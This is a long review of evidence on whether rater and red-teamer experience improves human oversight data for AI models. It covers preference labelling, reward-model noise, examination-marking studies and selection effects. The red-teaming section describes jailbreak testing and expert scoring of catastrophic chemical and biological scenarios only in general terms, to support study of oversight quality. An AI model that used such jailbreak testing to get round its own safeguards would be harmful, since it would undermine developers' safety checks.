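# Does annotator and red-teamer experience improve the quality of AI oversight data?

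## How human judgements train and test AI models, and what counts as experience

Oversight data consists of the human judgements and human-found failures that developers use to train, test or audit AI models. Raters, also called annotators or labellers, supply the judgements by grading what a model has written or saying which of two answers is better. Red-teamers find failures by deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or incorrectly, so that the developer can record and fix the problem. Early projects relied largely on crowdworkers from general freelance platforms. By late 2026 specialist platforms were recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more, as Malone reported in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026).

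Some of that money pays for experience, on the assumption that experienced people produce better data. Few studies have tested this assumption directly on raters of AI output or on red-teamers, so much of the relevant evidence comes from other kinds of rating work. "Experienced" can also describe both a doctor who has never rated a chatbot and a student who has rated fifty thousand answers. This section first explains how human judgements are used and what effects errors in them have, then distinguishes the kinds of experience.

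### From one label to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a model whether a tenant can end a lease early. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks the first. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents this comparison as a record with four items: the prompt, the two answers, and a label that is 1 if the rater preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise. Preference data is a large collection of such records.

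Developers collect raters' preferences in different formats. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers have documented, reports that for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt and then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can produce many bad pairs. Anthropic's early raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer they preferred. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the preferred answer is often just the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong.

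Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would favour. It gives each answer a single number, its reward score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

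Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A, a lead of 1 for A means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly.) According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the reward model's single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the rater's own psychology and culture and the on-screen interface.

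### What a wrong label does

If careful raters would prefer A nine times out of ten, the formula gives a score gap of about 2.2. If one label in five is then reversed at random, A's recorded share drops to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap that fits this share is about 1.05. The reward model still puts A ahead, but by less than half the original margin. Raters can cause this without malice. Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges some pairs carefully and guesses at random on the rest, and guessing on 40% of pairs has exactly the same effect as reversing one label in five.

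Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same in real reward models. Wu took HH-RLHF, a public set of roughly 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early work on Claude, reversed between 0 and 50% of its labels, and trained two reward models of different sizes on the results. The average score gap halved at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. But with 10% of labels reversed, the standard check, which is the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer watching that figure alone would probably not notice the problem.

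Wrong labels also affect the answers a reward model selects. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. With half the labels reversed, the model's picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores it gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Wu judged the picks using a reward model trained on the unaltered labels, so the experiment measures departure from the original dataset, which has errors of its own.

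It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps preserved most of it. This is a little surprising because, by the formula, a single wrong label has a larger effect on a clear pair than on a close one. Wu attributes the result to close pairs accounting for a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns. Raters also struggle with close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as dependent on the content and on how the two answers relate, with distraction as one cause. If experience helps anywhere, it would be most valuable on these pairs.

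It is hard to say how many labels are wrong in practice, because many preferences have no right answer to compare them with. Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many datasets. For HH-RLHF, *Optimal Transport* gives an estimate of 39%, while a model-based check in *RLTHF* (2025) flagged 25% of labels as suspect. There is some evidence that those 25% were wrong. A language model trained on the original data beat its starting version in 51.0% of comparisons, and one trained with the suspect labels reversed did so in 55.7%. On a second dataset, of preferences between summaries, reversing the suspect labels only raised the win rate from 59.4% to 60.2%.

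Some labels are perhaps better described as unstable than wrong. Wu asked 50 people from an online panel to compare pairs of answers and justify each choice. In 200 trials, the page asking for their justification showed the rejected answer as if they had picked it, and they did not object in 91% of these trials. Their choices matched the published HH-RLHF labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

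None of these experiments compares experienced raters with inexperienced ones. They show that rater error is common and harmful, which makes experience worth studying, but not whether experience reduces that error.

### Red-teaming as a second source

A red-teamer sends a model a message, or a long series of messages, to try to draw out something the developer does not want, such as instructions for making a poison. The transcript records the exchange. The red-teamer, a separate rater or another model then judges whether the attempt succeeded and how bad the result was.

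Some of this material is used directly in training. Chalkidis reports that, for its early Claude data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and choose the more harmful of two. Training should favour the less harmful reply, so this kind of red-teaming produces ordinary preference pairs from prompts written to provoke harmful replies.

Other transcripts serve as tests. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes checking the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods. A successful jailbreak can therefore remain useful as a test after the developer has fixed the flaw it exposed. The same overview mentions new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which models carry out the attacks.

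Developers bring in specialists to test for the gravest risks, where judging the results can be as difficult as attacking the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September 2026, describes experts in chemical and biological defence who developed catastrophic scenarios with the model. They scored each scenario from 0 to 4 for how much help the model gave and from 0 to 3 for feasibility. Two of the chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0. The recorded danger depended heavily on who was grading, even though the graders were qualified and used a written scale.

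### Feedback from AI models

Models now do much of the judging that raters used to do. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to generate the training and preference data. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) places this among several methods that turn a small amount of human writing into a large amount of training signal. Other methods use rubrics, which are written criteria that a model applies when it grades an answer. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision in subjects where no program can check the answer.

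Nobody outside the companies knows how far the replacement has gone. Lambert calls the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. The replacement is not complete, since according to Anthropic's system card the company still engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

People also make some judgements that each govern many others. They write the guidelines that raters or grading models follow, carry out audits, and set gold labels, the reference answers that count as correct when a developer scores someone's work. Managers mix items with known answers into a rater's queue as a check. Liu and colleagues describe expert inspection as the industry's current main method of quality control, but argue that it works poorly for preferences, on which two competent people may legitimately differ.

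凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on this labour market, describes a project of expert tasks in which several hundred people wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of what makes that answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor, the company that recruited them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

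An error in a rubric does more harm than an error in a single comparison because a grading model will repeat it on every answer it scores. This strengthens the case for having experienced people write rubrics. However, *JudgmentBench* notes a common assumption in the field that rubrics generated from reference answers are roughly as informative as those written by domain experts. If that is true, experts contribute mainly through the reference answers.

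### Five things called experience

One of the people in the Chinese report, under the pseudonym Katya, had worked as a journalist and in content marketing. Her first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined. The next one had her evaluating conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, and the induction call began 45 minutes after she had signed the contract. She was an experienced writer and a complete beginner at the task. To describe cases like hers, the word has to come apart into at least five pieces:

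- Tenure is how long, or over how many items, a person has done this particular task.
- Training is instruction or supervised practice, before or during the work.
- Feedback means that someone tells the person, after a judgement, whether it was right or how it differed from a reference.
- Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the output, such as medicine, law or programming.
- Familiarity with AI output comes from reading and using a lot of it, and includes a sense of how it tends to go wrong.

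Any of these can occur without the others. Most preference raters may well have tenure without feedback. A rater can compare ten thousand pairs and never learn which choices were mistakes, partly because many pairs have no agreed answer. Anthropic's early Claude project selected the most prolific crowdworkers and, as Chalkidis records, did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. The amount of work they had done is weak evidence of their accuracy.

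A person can just as easily have domain expertise without familiarity with AI, or the reverse. In the lease example, a property lawyer might see at once that answer B misstates the notice period, while a heavy chatbot user with no legal knowledge might distrust B because it cites a statute with suspicious fluency. Anthropic's system card describes an exercise that paired five PhD-level biologists with language model experts and asked each team to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant pathology specialists scored marginally higher than the three with general microbiologists. With only five teams, that margin is weak evidence, but the design shows that a developer can hire different people for the two kinds of knowledge.

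A developer should keep its raters if tenure itself improves data. But if the improvement comes from feedback, long service without it would add little, and the developer should spend its money on gold labels and on people to explain them.

### How to tell whether someone is good at it

Accuracy, the share of a rater's judgements that match the gold labels, can be badly misleading on its own because it combines two kinds of mistake. A miss is a flawed output that the rater accepts as sound, and a false alarm is a sound output that the rater marks as flawed. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs contain an error. A rater who accepts all 100 has 10 misses and no false alarms. A rater who catches 8 of the 10 errors but also marks 8 sound outputs as flawed has 2 misses and 8 false alarms. Both raters are 90% accurate, even though the first caught no errors, so the two kinds of mistake need to be counted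 separately. Experience might make raters more discerning, which would lower both counts, or only more suspicious, which would reduce misses but add false alarms.

Where gold labels are missing, researchers usually fall back on agreement, or how often raters give the same label. Raw agreement flatters raters who share a habit. Take two raters who agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and suppose that each picks the first output 70% of the time. If they chose independently of each other, both would pick the first output in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

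kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each rater had picked the first output half the time, the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.60. High agreement does not show that the ratings are correct. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made a panel of AI judges agree more with one another but no more with human raters.

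The simplest measure for red-teamers is success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. It depends on the target as well as the person. Developers keep patching what red-teamers find, so someone who is improving steadily may succeed less often against each new version of a model. Measuring severity, or how much harm the failure could do, requires a scale and a grader, and involves the difficulties that Anthropic's chemists ran into. Range is the number of different kinds of failure a person finds. Success rate doesn't measure range, since a red-teamer who makes one trick work fifty times can have a high success rate after finding only one kind of failure.

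## Whether raters become more accurate the longer they do the task

A developer can get experienced raters by keeping the same people on the job. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017), the largest study to follow people through months of one labelling task, found that they became faster but their accuracy hardly changed. It analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. However, the workers were labelling images, which is much easier than judging a chatbot's answer, and results vary more in studies of harder judgements.

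### Nine months of image labelling

Some workers marked part of a picture and described it in a phrase, and others wrote questions about a picture and answered them. A third group judged whether other people's questions and answers fitted the picture. This task, verification, is the closest to a rater's job. The descriptions were collected over nine months, and the data from the other two tasks over three.

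To look for trends, Hata and colleagues compared the start and end of each person's work among workers who had completed at least 100 tasks. Because the comparison is within raters, a difference between veterans and newcomers cannot be mistaken for learning.

| Task | All workers | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 2,674 | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
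| Questions and answers | 2,179 | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verification | 3,913 | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed more than these averages suggest. It typically rose or fell by about three points from start to finish, but the rises and falls mostly cancelled out. Some of that change is probably due to chance.

Speed changed much more. The time to verify one item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4 seconds by the end. It fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as is usual when people practise a skill.

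The workers' writing also became more repetitive. Hata and colleagues measured the share of two-word sequences that a worker had not repeated across consecutive tasks. This share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most workers changed only slightly, but about 7% of those writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions came to rely on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. These phrases are still correct, so an accuracy score would not reveal the repetition.

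If people barely change, their first few tasks should predict their last ones. Hata and colleagues tested this on question writers with at least 200 tasks. A worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the final tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. Guessing the overall average for everyone gave an error of 6.9 points. (Five tasks sounds like very little, but each called for 14 questions and answers, so the prediction rested on about 70 items.)

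Many workers showed a brief learning curve over their first few tasks and then levelled off. A model that allowed for this curve cut the error to 1.4 points when given 200 tasks. That probably understates the error, because for anyone who stopped soon after 200 tasks, the model's input included some of the work it was predicting. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found a similarly short early phase in tweet labelling, where the time people spent on each tweet dropped over roughly the first 25 and then flattened out.

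### Raising the pass mark

Accuracy could be stable because people were already doing their best, or because they had worked out how good their work needed to be and were aiming for that. To separate the two explanations, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to verification jobs with a pass mark of either 96% or 70%, and showed only some of them the pass mark and their current rating. The rating was the share of the last 30 attention checks (items with an obvious known answer) that the worker had got right. Workers who fell below the pass mark risked having their work rejected.

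Accuracy differed so little between conditions that the differences could be chance. Under the strict pass mark, workers averaged 95.2% when they could see the mark and 94.2% when they could not. Under the lenient mark of 70%, workers who could see it still averaged 93.6%, compared with 93.3% for those who could not.

The strict pass mark did affect who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see it, 200 stopped working once their rating fell below 96%. Hata and colleagues conclude that people leave when a job requires more than their natural level of accuracy. That is probably part of the reason, but people can also fall below a strict pass mark through bad luck. Someone who gets 95% of checks right on average has about a 45% chance of missing two or more out of 30, which is enough to put their rating below 96%. Whatever the reason, departures like these can change a group's average accuracy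 without anyone improving.

The experiment provides little evidence about tenure because workers completed only about ten tasks each on average, or some 40 minutes of work. The attention checks were also deliberately easy. In one, the phrase "A very tall sailboat" accompanied a photograph of a woman in a white dress. Such checks measure attention, but a rater can pay close attention to a chatbot's legal advice and still miss an error in it.

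### Limits of the image data

The nine-month data have a similar weakness, because people who start at 97.9% have almost no room to improve. Accuracy was lower on the other two tasks, which left more room. But Hata and colleagues attribute part of the difference to ambiguous questions, such as why a man in a picture is angry, and practice would not help people answer them.

The accuracy figures also depend on other workers' opinions, because an item counted as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it. A habit that the whole workforce shared would therefore have looked like accuracy. To check for this, Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority 98.2% of the time. They also had new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months later, and the majority verdict was the same for 99.3% of them. This is good evidence that majority vote was a sound standard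 for simple pictures, but it may not be for subtler judgements. *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement between people labelling persuasion techniques in text was an inadequate guide to whether their labels were correct.

The trend analysis covers 657 of the 2,674 describers and under 6% of the workers on each of the other tasks. It cannot show how people who left early would have done if they had stayed. Most of the people it covers had not done the work for long. The median describer among them worked about 23 hours, or roughly three working days, and only the busiest 1% of describers reached the equivalent of 45 full days. A full-time preference rater would pass the median within a week.

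### Examination markers

Marking exams is closer to judging a chatbot's answers, because markers read free text and judge its quality against a written scale. Testing companies also mix in answers that experts have already marked, which provides gold labels that do not depend on the marker's colleagues.

The largest of these studies is *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), which used data from English tests that about 1.7 million American schoolchildren took in 2017. It compared 644,670 scores by 1,329 raters with hidden expert scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, raters missed the expert score by 0.15 points on average, so if nearly all misses were by a single point, about 15% of scores were wrong. The raters clearly had room to improve, but as a group they did not. Their average error changed by less than 0.001 points a day. Individual raters' accuracy varied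 considerably from day to day, but in no common direction.

Raters who had worked on nine or more scoring projects were also no more accurate than those who had worked on fewer than four. Raters' qualifying test scores predicted their later accuracy, but only weakly. Differences between answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between raters accounted for about 3%. If the same is true of preference data, developers might gain more from sending hard items to several raters than from reserving them for experienced ones.

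All of these raters had trained, practised with feedback and passed the test before the measurements began, and supervisors kept auditing their work, so any short early learning phase was probably over. The result shows a plateau among trained raters and does not rule out earlier learning.

*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, used a series of checks to compare the marks given by markers of a national English writing test in England with those of an expert panel. On the shorter of two writing tasks, new markers began 0.9 of a mark too low on average, and experienced markers 0.4 too low. By the fifth check, the new markers had moved up by half a mark and the experienced ones by a quarter, so the new markers finished about where the experienced ones had started. Most other changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Seniority did not guarantee accuracy,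 since the highest-ranking markers began 0.8 of a mark too generous on the longer task. The markers knew that they were being checked and could lose their jobs over the results, so their everyday marking may have changed differently.

Experience can also make raters more consistent without making them more accurate. Davis (2014) cites earlier studies in which essay raters became more consistent with themselves as they gained experience, but not necessarily with other raters. This may be because each rater settles on their own standard.

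The best evidence for continued improvement comes from a smaller study, *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (Davis, 2016). Twenty experienced English teachers scored recordings from a speaking test in one session before training and three after it, with 100 recordings per session. Their consistency changed little after training, but their agreement with the reference scores kept rising, so measuring consistency alone would have missed the improvement. The most accurate teachers also took longer to decide and went back to the example recordings more often. This raises a concern about the speed gains on Mechanical Turk, because raters who learn to hurry as they gain experience may lose the habits that accurate raters have.

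Raters may also improve unevenly. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed 30 novices through four rounds of a semester-long course in marking essays by learners of English. Their performance developed in three stages rather than in a straight line, a pattern the paper compares to language acquisition. If new raters learn this way, a developer who tests them only once, early on, could easily misjudge them.

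Studies that compare experienced raters with less experienced people mostly find that long experience adds little to accuracy. In *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington had 97 examiners, 81 trainee teachers and 181 undergraduates mark the same English examination material. Overall, the groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but not more consistent than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016), the scores of 14 newly trained raters were about as reliable and valid as those of 16 highly experienced ones. However, the 14 new raters had first passed an accuracy test, so the result is weaker evidence about newcomers in general.

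Markers' standards can also drift over time. Hoskens and Wilson's *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001) reports that, over five periods, severe and lenient essay raters moved towards the average. Supervisors were receiving feedback on the raters at the time, so time on the task was not the only possible cause. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports stable scoring in mathematics, slightly harsher scoring of short English answers and mixed changes for essays across successive rounds of a large testing programme. Together these changes moved students' results by less than one point on scales hundreds of points wide. Small drifts like these matter less when developers monitor raters closely, but developers may not monitor preference raters as closely as testing companies monitor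 markers.

### Confidence, fatigue and drift on harder labels

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) is closer still to AI oversight. In this study, 25 people labelled techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated conversations that experts had checked and adjusted. Over about four weeks, each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 174 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

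On the second pass, people took 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6 and were more certain of their answers. Agreement between them barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as kappa, rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts and stayed flat among the others. People also changed many of their own labels, keeping on average only 65% of those for a given technique. Without gold labels, there is no direct way to tell how many of those changes were corrections.

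Markiewicz and colleagues tested this by using the labels to teach language models. Labels from the second pass worked slightly better. With 30 examples, a model's overlap with the test labels was 0.536, compared with 0.521 for first-pass labels. This is limited evidence that the annotators learned, because the test labels came from the same 25 people, all of whom had attended a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first pass. The second-pass labels may have followed the same conventions as the test labels.

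Annotation quality can also decline over a long project. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students labelling the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, their native language, over seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The median time between labels dropped from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 by the sixth batch, and two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying little attention to the tweets.

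The timing suggests that working faster did not cause the fall in agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Agreement depended much more on how close together in time the students labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues point to coursework deadlines, which spread the later batches over more days. The students could not see one another's labels in the software, but they may have sat together and talked, which would also explain near-perfect agreement within the same minute. If so, the early agreement was too high, and part of the apparent decline was not a loss of skill.

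Raters can also tire within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 small images in a row, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at the start, stayed near perfect for most of the session, slipped in the second half and partly recovered. These people were chosen because their accuracy changed so clearly, so their results show that such changes can happen but not how common they are. A developer who compares the start of one session with the end of another could mistake tiredness for a loss of skill.

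### Preference raters

There appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 that tracks preference raters' accuracy over months. Such a study would be difficult to do with public data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that preference datasets do not reliably identify the rater and usually leave out time on task, breaks, workload and what the rater had seen before. The paper also hypothesizes that long exposure to distressing material could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging over more raters would not remove the bias. It has no data on this yet.

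The little direct evidence on fatigue is weak. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), quality fell by 0.08 per hour among people making simple A-or-B choices and by 0.03 per hour among people using the paper's own, more detailed format. Each group had five people, so one or two tired individuals could explain the difference.

Results from examination marking may not carry over fully either, because markers score one answer at a time while preference raters compare two. *JudgmentBench* cites earlier evidence that novices and experienced raters are about equally reliable when they compare items. In its own data, which concern legal work, comparisons identified the better work more successfully than rubrics did at every level of rater experience. It did not follow raters over time, but its results give no reason to think that only experienced raters can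 compare well.

Another difficulty is that preference raters often disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs of answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared individuals' scores for pairs of similar prompts in two public datasets, counting scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in one dataset, PRISM, and on about a third in the other, PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so not all of these conflicts are errors.

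This much inconsistency would make a small effect of tenure very hard to detect. If experience raised the share of repeated choices from 68% to 70%, a researcher would need more than 8,000 repeated comparisons from new raters, and as many again from the same people later, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A large developer could collect that many by giving its raters pairs they have already judged.

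## Selection and attrition: why experienced raters can look better without having learned

A group of raters can become more accurate without any of them learning anything. Suppose a developer hires 100 raters. Half of them are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%, so the average is 80%. Over the next few months, 10 of the better half and 40 of the worse half leave. The remaining 50 average 86%. If the developer then hires replacements from the same pool, they will average 80%, and the veterans will seem to have gained six percentage points from experience.

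Attrition can also hide learning. Suppose everyone improves by six points, but 40 of the better raters leave for other jobs and only 10 of the weaker ones do. The remaining raters are 10 people at 96% and 40 at 76%, who average 80%, the same as the original group. Papay and Kraft (2014), in *Productivity Returns to Experience in the Teacher Labor Market*, warn that if the most effective teachers quit, a comparison of veterans with novices may show no benefit from experience even though teachers do improve.

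Most of the evidence below comes from teachers, online fact-checkers, Wikipedia editors and participants in psychology experiments. The arithmetic of selection and attrition is the same for preference raters, but the effects may differ in size.

### What goes into a rater's score

Papay and Kraft treat a teacher's effectiveness in a given year as a sum of the teacher's starting level, the effect of experience, the effect of that year on all teachers, and random error. Raters also face items of varying difficulty, so a model of their scores needs one more term:

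score = personal level + learning − item difficulty + date effect + noise

The personal level is fixed for each rater, and learning depends on tenure. The date effect covers anything that changes for everyone at once, such as new guidelines. Only the learning term represents improvement, but veterans and newcomers can differ in all the other terms.

Experienced raters can look worse than equally skilled newcomers if managers give them harder items because they trust them more. Suppose every rater gets 90% of ordinary items right and 70% of hard ones. If hard items make up a tenth of newcomers' work and half of veterans' work, newcomers score 88% and veterans score 80%.

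The gold labels can favour veterans if veterans wrote them. If 10 of every 100 items are borderline and the veterans have settled on a convention for them, newcomers who don't know the convention will match it about half the time and score about five points lower. That gap measures familiarity with the convention, which may or may not be a good one.

### Screening and removal

Developers often screen raters before they start. Chalkidis notes that Meta tested labellers for its Llama 2 models on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and grading answers, although it is unclear whether the people who supplied preference data took these tests. Screening raises the average baseline skill of the raters admitted. If a developer makes its tests stricter after a year, the newcomers will be better than the veterans from the start, and experience will appear to make raters worse.

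Developers can also remove raters later. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the removal of raters who give too many unexpected responses among the choices a developer must make, and finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a developer removed such raters halfway through a project, the labels would shift even if the remaining raters judged content exactly as before.

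Weak raters also drop out on their own, as many did in the pass-mark experiment by Hata and colleagues. Good raters may enjoy the work more and so do more of it. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), online workers marked disease names in abstracts of medical papers. Of the 346 people who took the entry test, 145 passed and completed at least one abstract. They averaged 0.764 on a score that penalises both missed names and wrongly marked ones, with 1 as perfect. The 23 who completed at least 100 abstracts averaged 0.791. The gap could come from practice, from better workers staying longer or, with only 23 people in the more experienced group, from chance.

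*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) provides the clearest example of screening in AI oversight. The study tested whether people could answer questions about a story they had not read by following a debate between two AI models that argued for different answers. Its 30 judges came from a platform that relies on referrals. They spent a week practising on 24 questions, with the correct answer shown after each, and then a week on 24 harder questions without being shown the answers.

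Khan and colleagues used this second week to choose which judges to keep. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low quality. That left 21 of the 30 judges. The agreement rule would have removed seven or eight, so the explanations probably removed only one or two more. They did not use the correct answers to select judges, because the experiment was meant to represent situations in which nobody knows them. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

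In the main test, the remaining judges were right 88% of the time when they followed debates. Selecting judges was reasonable for testing debate as a method, because the same people judged every format. But the 88% comes only from people who remained after selection had removed nearly a third of the recruits. If fresh recruits scored lower, it would be wrong to credit the whole difference to the judges' training and practice.

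Changes in accuracy over the project would be no easier to interpret. The judges worked through seven smaller batches over five weeks before the main test. Khan and colleagues changed the AI models, their instructions or the length of their arguments between batches, and used new questions each time. Accuracy in debates that the judges only read ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments. Learning may have contributed to this variation, but Khan and colleagues had stopped telling the judges whether they were right, to limit learning.

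### Tenure, start date and calendar date

Changing models create a deeper problem, because a rater's tenure grows at the same pace as the calendar. For someone who works continuously, tenure is simply today's date minus the start date. Suppose that scores rise by b points for each month of tenure, by c points for each calendar month, and by d points for each month later that a rater started. Since the date is the start date plus tenure, the total effect is:

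b × tenure + c × date + d × start = (b + c) × tenure + (c + d) × start

We can estimate b + c and c + d from the data, but not b, c and d separately. If raters' scores rise by one point a month, the raters may be learning at that rate. But they could just as well be learning nothing while the models' errors become easier to spot, or learning at two points a month while the errors become harder to spot. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

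This limit applies only to steady trends. If all raters improve sharply in their first two weeks, whichever month they start in, their scores will show a bend that neither the calendar date nor the start date can explain. Short learning phases are therefore much easier to establish than slow improvement over many months.

Researchers who study teachers have tried to get around the limit by making assumptions. Papay and Kraft describe one method that assumes teachers stop improving after ten years. Any later change in those teachers' results is then treated as a date effect, which researchers subtract from the results of newer teachers. If the veterans are still improving, researchers subtract that improvement too and underestimate how much newer teachers learn. Another method assumes that teachers don't change within bands of experience, such as years five to nine, and has the same weakness.

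Papay and Kraft used nine years of records on more than 3,500 teachers to compare methods of estimating improvement with experience, which relied on different assumptions. Teachers improved fastest at the start of their careers but kept improving after their first five years. Many researchers and policymakers had believed that improvement largely stopped after the first few years, so the choice of assumption mattered in practice.

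Raters' irregular hours make it slightly easier to separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. If two people start on the same day and one rates three times as many items, that person gains more experience over the same period. But the busier rater chose to do more, and may have been more capable or motivated from the beginning.

Raters recruited at different times can perform differently. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study in which online workers identified paraphrases in news interviews, recruited people in several rounds. Those recruited later passed fewer quality checks and took longer during training. The researchers could not explain why, and for later studies they recruited everyone at once.

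### Fact-checkers who came back

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) shows how these effects can combine. In May 2020, 100 workers on Mechanical Turk each judged the truth of eight statements about COVID-19, using a search engine to find evidence. The researchers repeated the task in June, July and August with 100 new workers each time. They also invited earlier workers back for a bonus of one cent. In June, 29 of the original 100 returned, and in August, 71 workers from the three earlier rounds did.

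With a few small exceptions, the returning workers were as accurate as people doing the task once, or more accurate. The researchers concluded that people learn from experience. However, the new workers were getting worse. On 24 statements that workers often misjudged, the researchers counted answers that cited an irrelevant web page and gave no real explanation:

| Month | Such answers among new workers | Seconds per statement, new workers | Seconds per statement, returning workers |
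|---|---|---|---|
| May | 15% | 222 | – |
| June | 20% | 168 | 190 |
| July | 51% | 182 | 199 |
| August | 75% | 140 | 213 |

The returning workers' average error stayed roughly stable over these months, while the new workers' error grew. The returning workers' lead was clearest between people who had started in May or June and new workers from July or August. This looks more like a difference between groups of recruits than like learning. The returning workers had also chosen to come back for almost no bonus, and they spent longer on each statement than new workers did, so they may already have been unusually conscientious when they started.

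The search engine's results also changed over time. When two workers entered the same query in the same month, 45% of their top ten results matched on average, compared with 14% when they entered it in different months. Even workers who judged the same statement could therefore see different evidence.

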